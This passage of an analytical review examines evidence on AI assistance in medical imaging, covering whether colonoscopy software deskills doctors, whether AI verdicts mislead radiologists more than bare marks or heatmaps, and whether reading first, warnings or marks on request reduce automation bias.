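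The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for 27.6 years on average. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without it, the rate was 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the doctors found no adenoma in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. The rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

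Doctors found about six large or otherwise advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, so the loss seems to have been among smaller growths, which are less dangerous but easier to overlook.

If the software caused this fall, many trials may have overstated its benefits. When a trial compares the same doctors with and without AI, using the AI may already have worsened their unassisted performance. At the Polish centres, the doctors' detection rate was 28.4 percent before they had the software. Afterwards, it was 25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without it. Comparing only the last two rates would show an improvement, even though both are lower than the original rate.

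The same figure also gives reason to doubt that lost skill is the whole explanation. This brand of software raised detection by a relative 20 percent or so in a randomised trial. The Polish doctors should therefore have reached about 34 percent on AI days if their patients were similar and their skill undiminished. Something apparently lowered detection whether the software was on or off. The doctors may have been searching less carefully even with the boxes in view, which would still be a form of dependence, or the cause may have been unrelated to AI.

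Budzyń and colleagues mention another plausible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have hurried because they had more patients, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera. Patients from the waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas to find. The study had no comparison centre that went through the same changes without introducing AI.

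The fall was also uneven. The centre with the highest starting rate fell 12 points from 39.7 percent, while the two with the lowest rates fell much less. As with the best readers in the British trial, some of the top centre's early success may have been luck, which could explain why its rate fell most. Luck is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, since nobody selected the four centres for having done well.

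Outside experts raised similar doubts. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the loss. His comments appear in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of reactions, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called it "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

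The letter writers disagree about what the effect would mean if it is real. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe it as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can give more attention to others. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might spend the effort on exposing the whole bowel wall, which the software can't do for her. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear. Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when boxes were available, and they infer that doctors wait for the software's cues and stop searching systematically.

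Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 27 years. The doctors may have kept their skill but become less attentive because they were used to having help. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Attention would probably recover faster than a decayed skill, and later studies allow a rough check on whether it does.

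### Studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having previously done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

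| Share of colonoscopies with a find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found clearly more with the boxes. Once the software was removed, they did about as well as before they had it, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the software neither taught the doctors anything lasting nor reduced their skill.

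These results weaken the case for lasting harm, but they contradict the Polish study less than they seem to. With only six experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors' decline was probably in detecting small growths. Most importantly, the boxes gave the experienced Norwegians no measurable help. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the software and not used it effectively. If they paid little attention to it, they had little reason to become dependent on it.

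The inexperienced doctors did benefit from the boxes, so their results are a better test of dependence. But they were also still learning. On average, their last colonoscopies in the study came nearly two years after their first, and practice over that time could have made up for a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, too few to say much about any of those three doctors.

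*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study of one centre over three years, also found no decline. Half of the centre's colonoscopy rooms had the software during that time, and the study compared 2,356 patients from those rooms with 2,356 similar patients from the others. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before the software arrived kept up a higher rate in the rooms without it. Those who had found them in fewer patients showed no significant change.

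The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this a reassuring signal but notes that some of the researchers developed the software. It contrasts the result with a decline in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists". That description is wrong, because all the Polish doctors were highly experienced. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years, and a general improvement could hide some loss of unaided skill.

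Critics also noticed that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without the software and 16 in the rooms with it, although the groups were the same size. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by a member of the research team, answers that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly have needed a box to see them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but imperfect matching also makes the study's other comparisons between the groups less secure. The reply adds that studies of lost skill differ too much in their periods, populations and methods to allow a definitive conclusion.

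Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured performance after the software had been permanently removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Most of the Norwegian doctors had to examine about 100 or more patients without it, and could have got back into the habit of searching for themselves. If so, the loss in Poland was real but temporary. However, the Japanese doctors also alternated between rooms with and without the software, and their detection did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

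A temporary loss would matter less to a hospital that decides to give up its software than to one that relies on its doctors to take over when the system fails. Doctors at the second hospital, like those in Poland, would have been using the boxes until the day before, and they would examine their first patients before their skills had recovered.

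## Does concluding do more harm than pointing when the AI is wrong?

When software marks suspicious areas on a scan, a radiologist can miss some of the cancers it leaves unmarked, but a wrong verdict might make her miss more. To test this, researchers would have to show people the same cases with the same machine errors and change only the form of the output. Few studies of medical AI do this, and most compare one kind of output with none. Aviation researchers came closer to such a test in 2001.

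### Where the ice is, or what to do about it

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. Either can cause a stall, but pilots recover in nearly opposite ways, lowering the nose after a wing stall and raising it after a tailplane stall. Sarter and Schroeder tested two displays meant to help pilots respond to icing. A "status" display told pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tail and left the response to them, while a "command" display also recommended a response, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing, nine with no aid, nine with the status display and nine with the command display.

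Both displays helped pilots when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with none, and the command display hurt their performance more. According to Manzey and colleagues, the main reason was that pilots followed the aid even though they could feel, without having to search for evidence, that the aircraft's movement contradicted it.

This is some of the best evidence for having a machine stop short of giving an answer. But the status display did more than mark a place to look. A radiologist can examine a marked spot and reject it, whereas the display gave pilots the system's conclusion about where the ice was. That location was the diagnosis, and it largely determined the right response. Sarter and Schroeder, with only nine pilots per group, were therefore comparing a diagnosis with a diagnosis plus an instruction. Their results can't show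 whether a mark alone would have been safer than either.

According to Manzey and colleagues, Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2007 study of command-and-control decisions. Wrong advice lowered accuracy most when the aid recommended one option as the best.

Giving people more information can also reduce the harm. *Supporting trust calibration* (2006) describes a later icing experiment in which some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others also saw continual updates on its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and more often reversed a response that wasn't working. A confidence level is another conclusion by the machine, so more conclusions don't always mean more harm.

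### Eighteen experiments on degrees of automation

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for a pattern across 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted an aid as more automated if it did more of the work at one of the four stages, from gathering information to carrying out an action, or if it extended to a later stage. Within each experiment, they ranked the aids twice, once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed with them. Aids whose results did not differ significantly shared a rank.

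They calculated Kendall's tau from the two rankings in each experiment, then averaged it across experiments. Tau is a correlation that ranges from −1, when performance falls with every increase in automation, to 1, when it rises with every increase.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.337 |
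| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.294 |

All three averages differ significantly from zero, though the last one only barely does. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments that compared an aid supporting only the analysis of information with one that also supported the choice of action. In these experiments, the correlation for performance was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers concluded that people are most vulnerable once automation moves from analysing information to selecting an action. They suggest that choosing their own actions helps people stay aware of what is going on.

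This boundary between analysis and recommended action gives little support to a ban on verdicts. A diagnosis is a form of analysis, so "this is probably cancer" belongs in the same category as a bare mark. Of the three, only "recall this woman" recommends an action. Someone who accepts the finding has a reason to withhold recommended actions, but not diagnoses.

The figure of −0.90 is also less certain than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch ran both. In one of them, published in 2012, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system and repaired its faults. One aid diagnosed the fault, another also listed the steps needed to fix it, and a third carried out those steps once the student confirmed them. Students had trouble returning to manual work after using the aid that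 carried out repairs, but not after using the aids that only diagnosed faults or recommended repairs.

Coping with a breakdown is also different from catching a mistake. After a breakdown, people know the automation has stopped and have to do the task by hand, much like the Polish doctors on days without the polyp software. A radiologist who receives a wrong verdict has no such warning. Sarter and Schroeder did test wrong output, but the meta-analysis includes their experiment only in its results on performance while the automation worked.

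Manzey and colleagues also tested wrong diagnoses and found automation bias with all three aids, regardless of how much else the aid did. They also describe two earlier studies of essentially the same task, in which the aid gave a diagnosis and suggested what to do. In one, 21 percent of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75 percent did. Both studies used the same kind of output, so something else must have caused most of the difference, as one would expect on the systems view.

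Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the meta-analysis applies to complex workplaces. Only four of its 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Of these, only a study of air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and that performance had zero correlation with the degree of automation. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear-plant operators, more automation made no difference to routine performance and improved the operators' awareness of the situation.

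They accept that the meta-analysis supports predictions about simple tasks. Reading mammograms is hard to classify as simple or complex. It resembles a laboratory task because it is one kind of judgment repeated thousands of times, but the people who do it have years of training.

### Wrong verdicts on mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how wrong verdicts affect radiologists. Each verdict was a category from BI-RADS, a standard set of mammogram categories that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the share of mammograms that radiologists categorized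 correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. But the gap between the columns probably overstates the harm and doesn't measure over-reliance, because correct suggestions should have raised the figures in the left column. Choosing the wrong category is also not always as serious as missing a cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

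These losses look larger than those in most studies of marks, but they can't be compared directly, even with those in the Nottingham study. AuntMinnie reports that readers' median sensitivity in that study fell by 32 points on cancers that the AI missed. The Nottingham study measured whether readers found a cancer, while Dratsch and colleagues measured whether readers chose the right category. Neither experiment isolated one form of output, because the Nottingham marks had scores and the interface in Dratsch's study offered a heatmap as well as a category.

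Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, also combined pointing and concluding. Radiologists in Stockholm read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. The software marked suspicious spots, scored each examination and classed it as positive or negative. With the software, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 percent and their specificity rose from 67 to 86 percent. Both moved towards the software's own sensitivity and specificity of 69 and 96 percent.

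People who argue that marks can do no harm assume that a reader never withdraws a recall because of the software. In Stockholm, the two readers of each mammogram changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear when they had the AI, and only six from clear to suspicious. Ordinary inconsistency would have produced a more even split. Of the 168 changes to clear, 57 were for women with cancer. In normal screening, a much larger share of such changes would be correct, because so few women have cancer. The study can't show whether the readers were responding to the verdict, the score or the absence of marks.

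A wrong assessment can also affect what a doctor does even when she seems to have rejected it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents read breast images alongside AI estimates of the patient's risk. Wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the residents' accuracy in choosing a BI-RADS category, but they did reduce their accuracy in choosing what to do next. In 19.4 percent of the cases that residents categorised correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still managed the patient as the estimate implied. They chose the wrong category but the right management in 4.3 percent of evaluations.

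These residents were trainees in a simulation, so practising radiologists might behave differently. But the result complicates the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues proposed, because the AI's estimate was on the analysis side of it and the residents still carried the error into their own choice of action.

### Adding a heatmap to a verdict

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's output. When it appears next to a verdict, the doctor can check the coloured areas for evidence that the verdict is wrong. If pointing protects judgment, a wrong verdict should do less harm with a heatmap than without one.

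Jabbour and colleagues tested this by asking clinicians in 13 American states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, 73.0 percent of diagnoses were correct, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers then showed the clinicians predictions from a standard model or a systematically biased one, with or without an image-based explanation.

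| Accuracy of diagnosis | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered only 2.2 of those points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two thirds of the participants had not known that an AI could be biased against particular groups of patients, so they may not have known what to look for in the explanations.

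Pesapane and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit in mammography. Six breast radiologists assessed 200 examinations without AI, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heatmap, waiting at least a month between sessions. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 percent of the suggestions by one category, making them wrong but plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports how often the altered suggestions led to biased decisions.

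| Biased decisions on altered cases | Category only | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw the AI's category first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Radiologist made her own assessment first | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps roughly halved the rate in both cases, but a wrong suggestion still misled the radiologists about one time in six. For cases where radiologists saw the category first, the researchers' statistical model estimates that heatmaps multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 0.56, a smaller effect than the 0.38 that the raw counts imply.

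The order of the sessions could also explain some of the improvement. The heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had read the same examinations twice and had a whole session to notice that the AI was often wrong. The altered suggestions may also have been unusually easy to catch with a heatmap. If the original model produced the heatmaps, they showed what had led it to its original category, not the one the researchers substituted. When a real AI makes a mistake, its heatmap and verdict come from the same faulty analysis, so the heatmap may make the mistake look better supported.

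Other research gives some reason to worry about that. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists said that a plausible heatmap, combined with an AI certainty of 70 to 80 percent, led them to revise their own decisions. The heatmap alone did not significantly improve their accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. An AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5 percent, not a significant improvement. That average doesn't show what happened on the scans the AI got wrong, so it is only weak evidence against Pesapane and colleagues' result.

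### Marks and verdicts compared directly

No published experiment seems to have given the same readers bare marks on some cases and verdicts on others, in random order, and counted how often they corrected the AI's mistakes. *Automation in visual inspection tasks* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2018) comes fairly close, but with different people in each group. It asked 140 people to look for prohibited items in X-ray images of cabin bags. Those whose system showed the location of a detected item found more items and responded faster than those whose system indicated only that the bag contained one.

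In *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, Goh (2005) similarly compared a green circle around a suspected item with a green border around the whole image. People made better use of the circle. When Goh took the aids away, those who had used one did better than people who had never had help, and the advantage was greatest for those who had used the more reliable circle. The opposite happened to the Polish doctors, but Goh's participants were still learning to recognise the items, and the circle had shown them examples.

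The circle and the border both tell the screener that the bag probably contains something, so these experiments compare a verdict with a location to a verdict without one. Someone who receives only a verdict has less to check. In *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance*, participants looked for knives in baggage with an aid whose written verdict was right 93 percent of the time. Their results came closest to the least efficient strategy the researchers considered, in which people defer to the aid instead of combining its verdict well with what they see.

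Experiments with text have had mixed results on whether a wrong output does less harm when it doesn't give a single answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that showing people a model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions where the model was right, with no sign of harm where it was wrong. A fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found the same when people were shown evidence without a verdict. But in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled people judging tutoring decisions whether they came as labels, written reasoning or highlighted text.

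*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing pointing and concluding within the same readers. In the experiment, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They first judged each image alone, then saw a heatmap, and later received the AI's verdict on the whole examination with a confidence level. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

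| Accuracy | Without AI | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, all participants | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| AI right, all participants | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |

When the AI was wrong, participants lost 4.8 points in total, 3.5 of them before they saw the verdict. Pointing therefore appeared to do most of the harm, but the changes on these examinations were not statistically significant. Showing the heatmap first made the verdict look less harmful, since the verdict could not mislead people whom the heatmap had already misled. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones.

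A heatmap also differs from a mark because it shows which areas the AI used to reach its answer, even when that answer is "no abnormality". Participants therefore never saw the equivalent of an unmarked mammogram, and the experiment can't show how they would have responded to one.

The verdict was much more helpful when the AI was right. Suppose an output raises accuracy by *g* points when the AI is right and lowers it by *h* points when the AI is wrong. The output improves average accuracy if the AI is right in more than *h*/(*g* + *h*) of cases. For the heatmap and verdict together, *g* is 13.4 and *h* is 4.8, so the AI needs to be right only about 26 percent of the time. For the heatmap alone, *g* is zero, so it would not improve average accuracy however often the AI was right.

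The verdict is the better choice for average accuracy. When the AI was wrong, the two stages differed by only 1.3 points, which is too little to favour either.

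## Can procedure repair what pointing does?

In the radiographers' experiment, seeing a heatmap rather than a verdict made little difference when the AI was wrong. On the systems view, more depends on factors such as when people see the output, how much time they have and whether their own first opinion counts. A hospital can change these without buying new software.

Better procedures could prevent many missed cancers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, calculated how much readers in the British trial could have gained from the software's marks. Without the software, readers failed to recall women with cancer in 741 of 2,994 readings, and the software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those 741. The marks made no significant difference in the trial, but if readers had acted on every correct mark and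 still recalled every cancer they found without the software, their miss rate would have fallen from 24.7 to 14.3 percent.

### Reading first

The oldest remedy is to withhold the program's marks until the radiologist has finished her own search. The FDA (2002) describes Second Look, an early program, as bringing suspicious regions to the radiologist's attention "after the initial reading has been completed".

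When the radiologist reads the image first, the software's marks can't draw her eyes away from the rest of it during her first search, and she judges each suspicious spot before she knows whether the software has marked it. But she can still change her mind after seeing the marks, and she may search less carefully because she knows she will see them.

Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested whether people search an image less thoroughly at first when software will mark it afterward. They asked 52 untrained people to look for clusters of tiny calcium deposits in artificial images, with and without the software, and tracked the eyes of 48 of them. Participants covered significantly less of the image in their first search when marks were to follow. They found more of the marked clusters with the software than without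 it, and their results on unmarked clusters did not differ significantly.

The first search weakened, but the experiment doesn't show that people found fewer unmarked clusters as a result. They may have made up for it by looking again once the marks appeared, or skipped only the least promising areas. There may also have been too few unmarked clusters to reveal a loss. In the team's next experiments, the software left only four of the 40 clusters in each set unmarked.

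A weaker first search would also distort studies that compare, in a single sitting, a reader's answers before and after she sees the marks. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers when she works alone, 77 when she expects marks but before seeing them, and 83 after seeing them. Such a study would show that the software helped her find six more cancers, when she found only three more than she would have alone.

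The University of Warwick researchers who had pasted tumours into mammograms compared the two orders. Twenty untrained people searched 1,000 images containing 100 tumours in each of two sessions. In one session, red boxes were on the images from the start. In the other, participants gave an answer, then saw the boxes and answered again. Answering first cut the share of tumours they missed from 29 to 21 percent, and false alarms did not rise.

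The improvement came from images with a box in the wrong place. On images with a tumour and no box, the order made no significant difference. But when participants answered first, they missed 11 percent of the correctly boxed tumours, compared with 6 percent when the boxes were there from the start. They may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

Participants don't seem to have used the second look to search again. Their first answers took 1.25 seconds on average and their second answers about half a second. The researchers suspect that some participants took a box as a sign that they had missed something and changed their answer to "present". If the box was in the wrong place, they would have got credit for a tumour they never saw, since they didn't have to say where it was. But one would then expect more false alarms too.

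Reading first is also hard to maintain in a busy clinic. In a study described in the radiology journal AJR (2018), showing marks during the reading of three-dimensional mammograms cut reading time by 29.2 percent without making readers less accurate. A radiologist who waits for the marks loses much of that saving, and then has to check them. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, found that each additional mark lengthened the median reading time by 4.35 percent, or about 19 percent for four marks. A radiologist with a long queue may glance at the images, open the marks and only then start searching properly, which technically follows the rule but gives her none of its benefit.

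Advisers to the FDA wanted manufacturers to test their software both with marks shown after the reading and with marks shown during it, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD*. Such tests would at least show what happens when readers see the marks before finishing their own reading.

A worklist can defeat the rule that radiologists form their own opinion before seeing the AI's, even before they open an image. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software that let radiologists see in advance which examinations the AI had tagged as normal and read those in quick succession in a separate tab. Some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations there, then switched to a different program for the rest, partly because it made discussions with colleagues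 more convenient. As a result, they knew the AI's opinion before they could form their own.

### Instructions and warnings

Hospitals could instead tell readers how to use the marks. Hartswood, Procter and Williams (1998), in *Prompting in practice*, did this thoroughly with five radiologists at a Scottish screening centre. They explained how the software worked and which abnormalities it might miss. They asked the radiologists to examine the films first, and told them to use a mark only as a cue to look at a spot, never as evidence of what the spot was.

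In 11 of 16 interviews after sessions with marks, the radiologists said the marks had affected at least one recall decision. Some of this influence was legitimate, because the marks had shown them things they had overlooked. But they also found the absence of a mark reassuring, and one of them called it "falsely reassuring sometimes". The same radiologist said she had recalled a woman she was undecided about because the software had marked the spot.

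The radiologists also learned to dismiss marks without a proper look at the film. One said the software marked the bottom edge so often that she sometimes gave it only a quick glance, and she worried that one day a tumour would be there. Hartswood and colleagues concluded that asking radiologists not to treat marks as evidence was not enough, and that they might be doing so involuntarily.

Stronger warnings have had some success in the laboratory. The Warwick group told some untrained participants that the boxes helped people find cancers, and others that the boxes could make them miss a cancer. This mild warning made no difference. In the next experiment, where half of the images contained a tumour, the researchers urged one group to use the boxes and told the other to ignore them because they were often wrong. The warned group missed fewer tumours when the box was in the wrong place, raised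 fewer false alarms, and found about as many of the correctly boxed tumours.

When only one image in ten contained a tumour, still far more than in screening, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses. In both experiments, the warning did not significantly help participants find tumours on images without a box. No group received neutral instructions, so some of the difference may be because the encouragement made people perform worse.

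A warning that software is often wrong will also wear off if the software is usually right. Alberdi and colleagues suggested in 2005 that hospitals mix fictitious cases with wrong marks into readers' ordinary work, rarely but often enough to remind them of the kinds of errors the software makes. Under the earlier assumptions, a British reader whose software misses 5 percent of cancers would come across only two of its misses a year. One fictitious miss a month would give her 12 more, with immediate feedback on each. The hospital could also use these cases to estimate her correction rate. But she would spend time on cases that help no patient, and too many of them would make her distrust the software more than she should.

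### Marks on request

Even when readers examine the image first or receive warnings, they can still take a missing mark as a sign that an area is normal. The system described in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) avoids this for most of the image by showing marks only where the reader clicks. If the software has found something suspicious at that spot, it outlines the finding and shows a malignancy score.

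If the software shows its findings only where the radiologist clicks, a part of the image she hasn't clicked on looks the same whether or not the software found anything there. The missing mark therefore doesn't change the odds of cancer in that part, and she has no reason to search it less carefully.

Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who had learned to read mammograms tried the system on 120 cases, 40 of them women with a tumour that radiologists had missed at screening. The researchers measured performance as the average share of tumours a reader located while recalling no more than 10 percent of healthy women. They also calculated how each reader would have done if she had worked without seeing the software's output and a formula had then averaged her suspicion scores with the software's.

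| Tumours located | Without software | Marks on request | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| 5 non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All 9 readers | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall improvement with marks on request was statistically significant, and reading took no longer. But most of the improvement came from the non-radiologists, and one of the four radiologists did worse. The overall result also doesn't show how readers did on the seven cancers the software missed.

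If software shows a mark only where the reader clicks, it can't help her find a tumour she overlooks. The software had correctly outlined 41 tumour regions in these images, but the radiologists on average neither clicked on nor reported 6.5 of them. The FDA's early estimate was that readers had overlooked about half of the cancers that screening missed, and marking software was meant to catch those. Showing marks only on request did keep about half of the false marks from appearing and distracting the radiologists.

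The reader still learns something when she clicks on a spot and no mark appears. In the earlier illustration, a missing mark on a spot she had already noticed divided the odds of cancer by seven. In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) found that untrained people relied heavily on such results. Participants in their first experiment typically clicked on more than 100 spots where the software had no mark to show, and reported a cluster at only about 1 percent of them. When a mark appeared, they reported a cluster 93 percent of the time if the mark was correct and 71 percent if it was false. Nearly all the unmarked spots were harmless, so participants were usually right to dismiss them. But if they clicked on one of the few clusters the software had missed, they probably dismissed that too.

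Showing marks on request did not significantly change how many clusters these participants found (67.3 percent without the software and 65.7 percent with it) or how much of the image they looked at. They typically clicked on only 15 of the 36 clusters that the software had a correct mark for, so it had little chance to help.

An experiment with students had a better result. The software showed its finding in a text box only after a student had selected a spot. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports that this helped slightly when targets were rare but not when they were common, and that the software's misses did not affect performance. This is consistent with people continuing to search because nothing in the rest of the image gave them a reason to stop.

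People may not ask for help, though. In another Warwick experiment, participants could choose to see all the boxes on an image after giving a first answer, but did so only about a third of the time. They missed 32 percent of the tumours, compared with 26 percent when the boxes appeared automatically. But they raised false alarms on 17 percent of healthy images instead of 30 percent, so the better option is not obvious for a clinic short of appointments.

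### Graded marks

An ordinary detector marks a spot just above its threshold but not one just below it, although the two are almost equally suspicious. A graded mark shows how suspicious a spot is. Du-Crow and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Cunningham and colleagues tested graded marks with untrained people who searched for patches of dots of a particular colour. The colour of the outline around each patch showed how likely that patch was to be the target, and people did better with these outlines than with all-or-nothing marks.

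Much of the benefit of grading every patch seems to come from people weighing the marked items better, rather than from leaving no patch unmarked. In a later version of the experiment, graded marks appeared only on patches that would have received ordinary ones, and people still did better than with ordinary marks. The Nottingham readers had numerical scores next to their marks, and they still found far fewer of the cancers that the software missed than they had without the software.

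A score for the whole image can also affect how long people search. In the second experiment in *Suspicious minds*, participants could click for marks in both conditions, but in one they also saw a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the image was to contain a cluster. They spent over 10 percent longer on images scored above 5, and over 5 percent less time on those scored below 4. They also reported more false clusters on high-scoring images. If the software misses a cluster and so gives the image a low score, people will search that image less when they should search it more.

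Graded marks are also a step from pointing towards concluding.

### Answering before the advice appears

When an AI gives verdicts, the equivalent of reading first is to have the person record her own answer before seeing the AI's. This is one form of "cognitive forcing", a design that pushes people to think for themselves before they accept advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) links the idea to influential 2021 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues. In its summary of earlier research, *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that designs that make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance, but people like them less.

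The mammography evidence for having radiologists answer before they see the AI's suggestion is weak. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment with altered AI categories, wrong suggestions misled radiologists who made their own assessment first almost as often as those who saw the AI's category first.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests one reason why a first answer may not hold. It examines 206 trials in which 27 people answered a puzzle, rated their confidence from one to five, and then saw that the AI had a different answer. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right, which makes the odds about nine times as high for the least confident as for the most confident. The analysis was exploratory and had no group that saw the advice first, so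 it can't show how much answering first helped. But if radiologists behave the same way, one who has noticed a faint shadow will give way to the software more readily than one who is sure of a tumour, and software tends to miss the faint ones.

People who have already answered also reject good advice. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, doctors read chest X-rays alone and then with the software's marks. They accepted the software's finding for only 78 of 117 abnormalities they had missed the first time, and for 55 percent of the less obvious ones.

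Incentives can also make people more careful with verdicts. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice almost stopped saying they didn't know, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. Radiologists already have strong reasons to be accurate, so a hospital would probably gain less from rewarding accuracy.

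### Which remedies help with unmarked findings?

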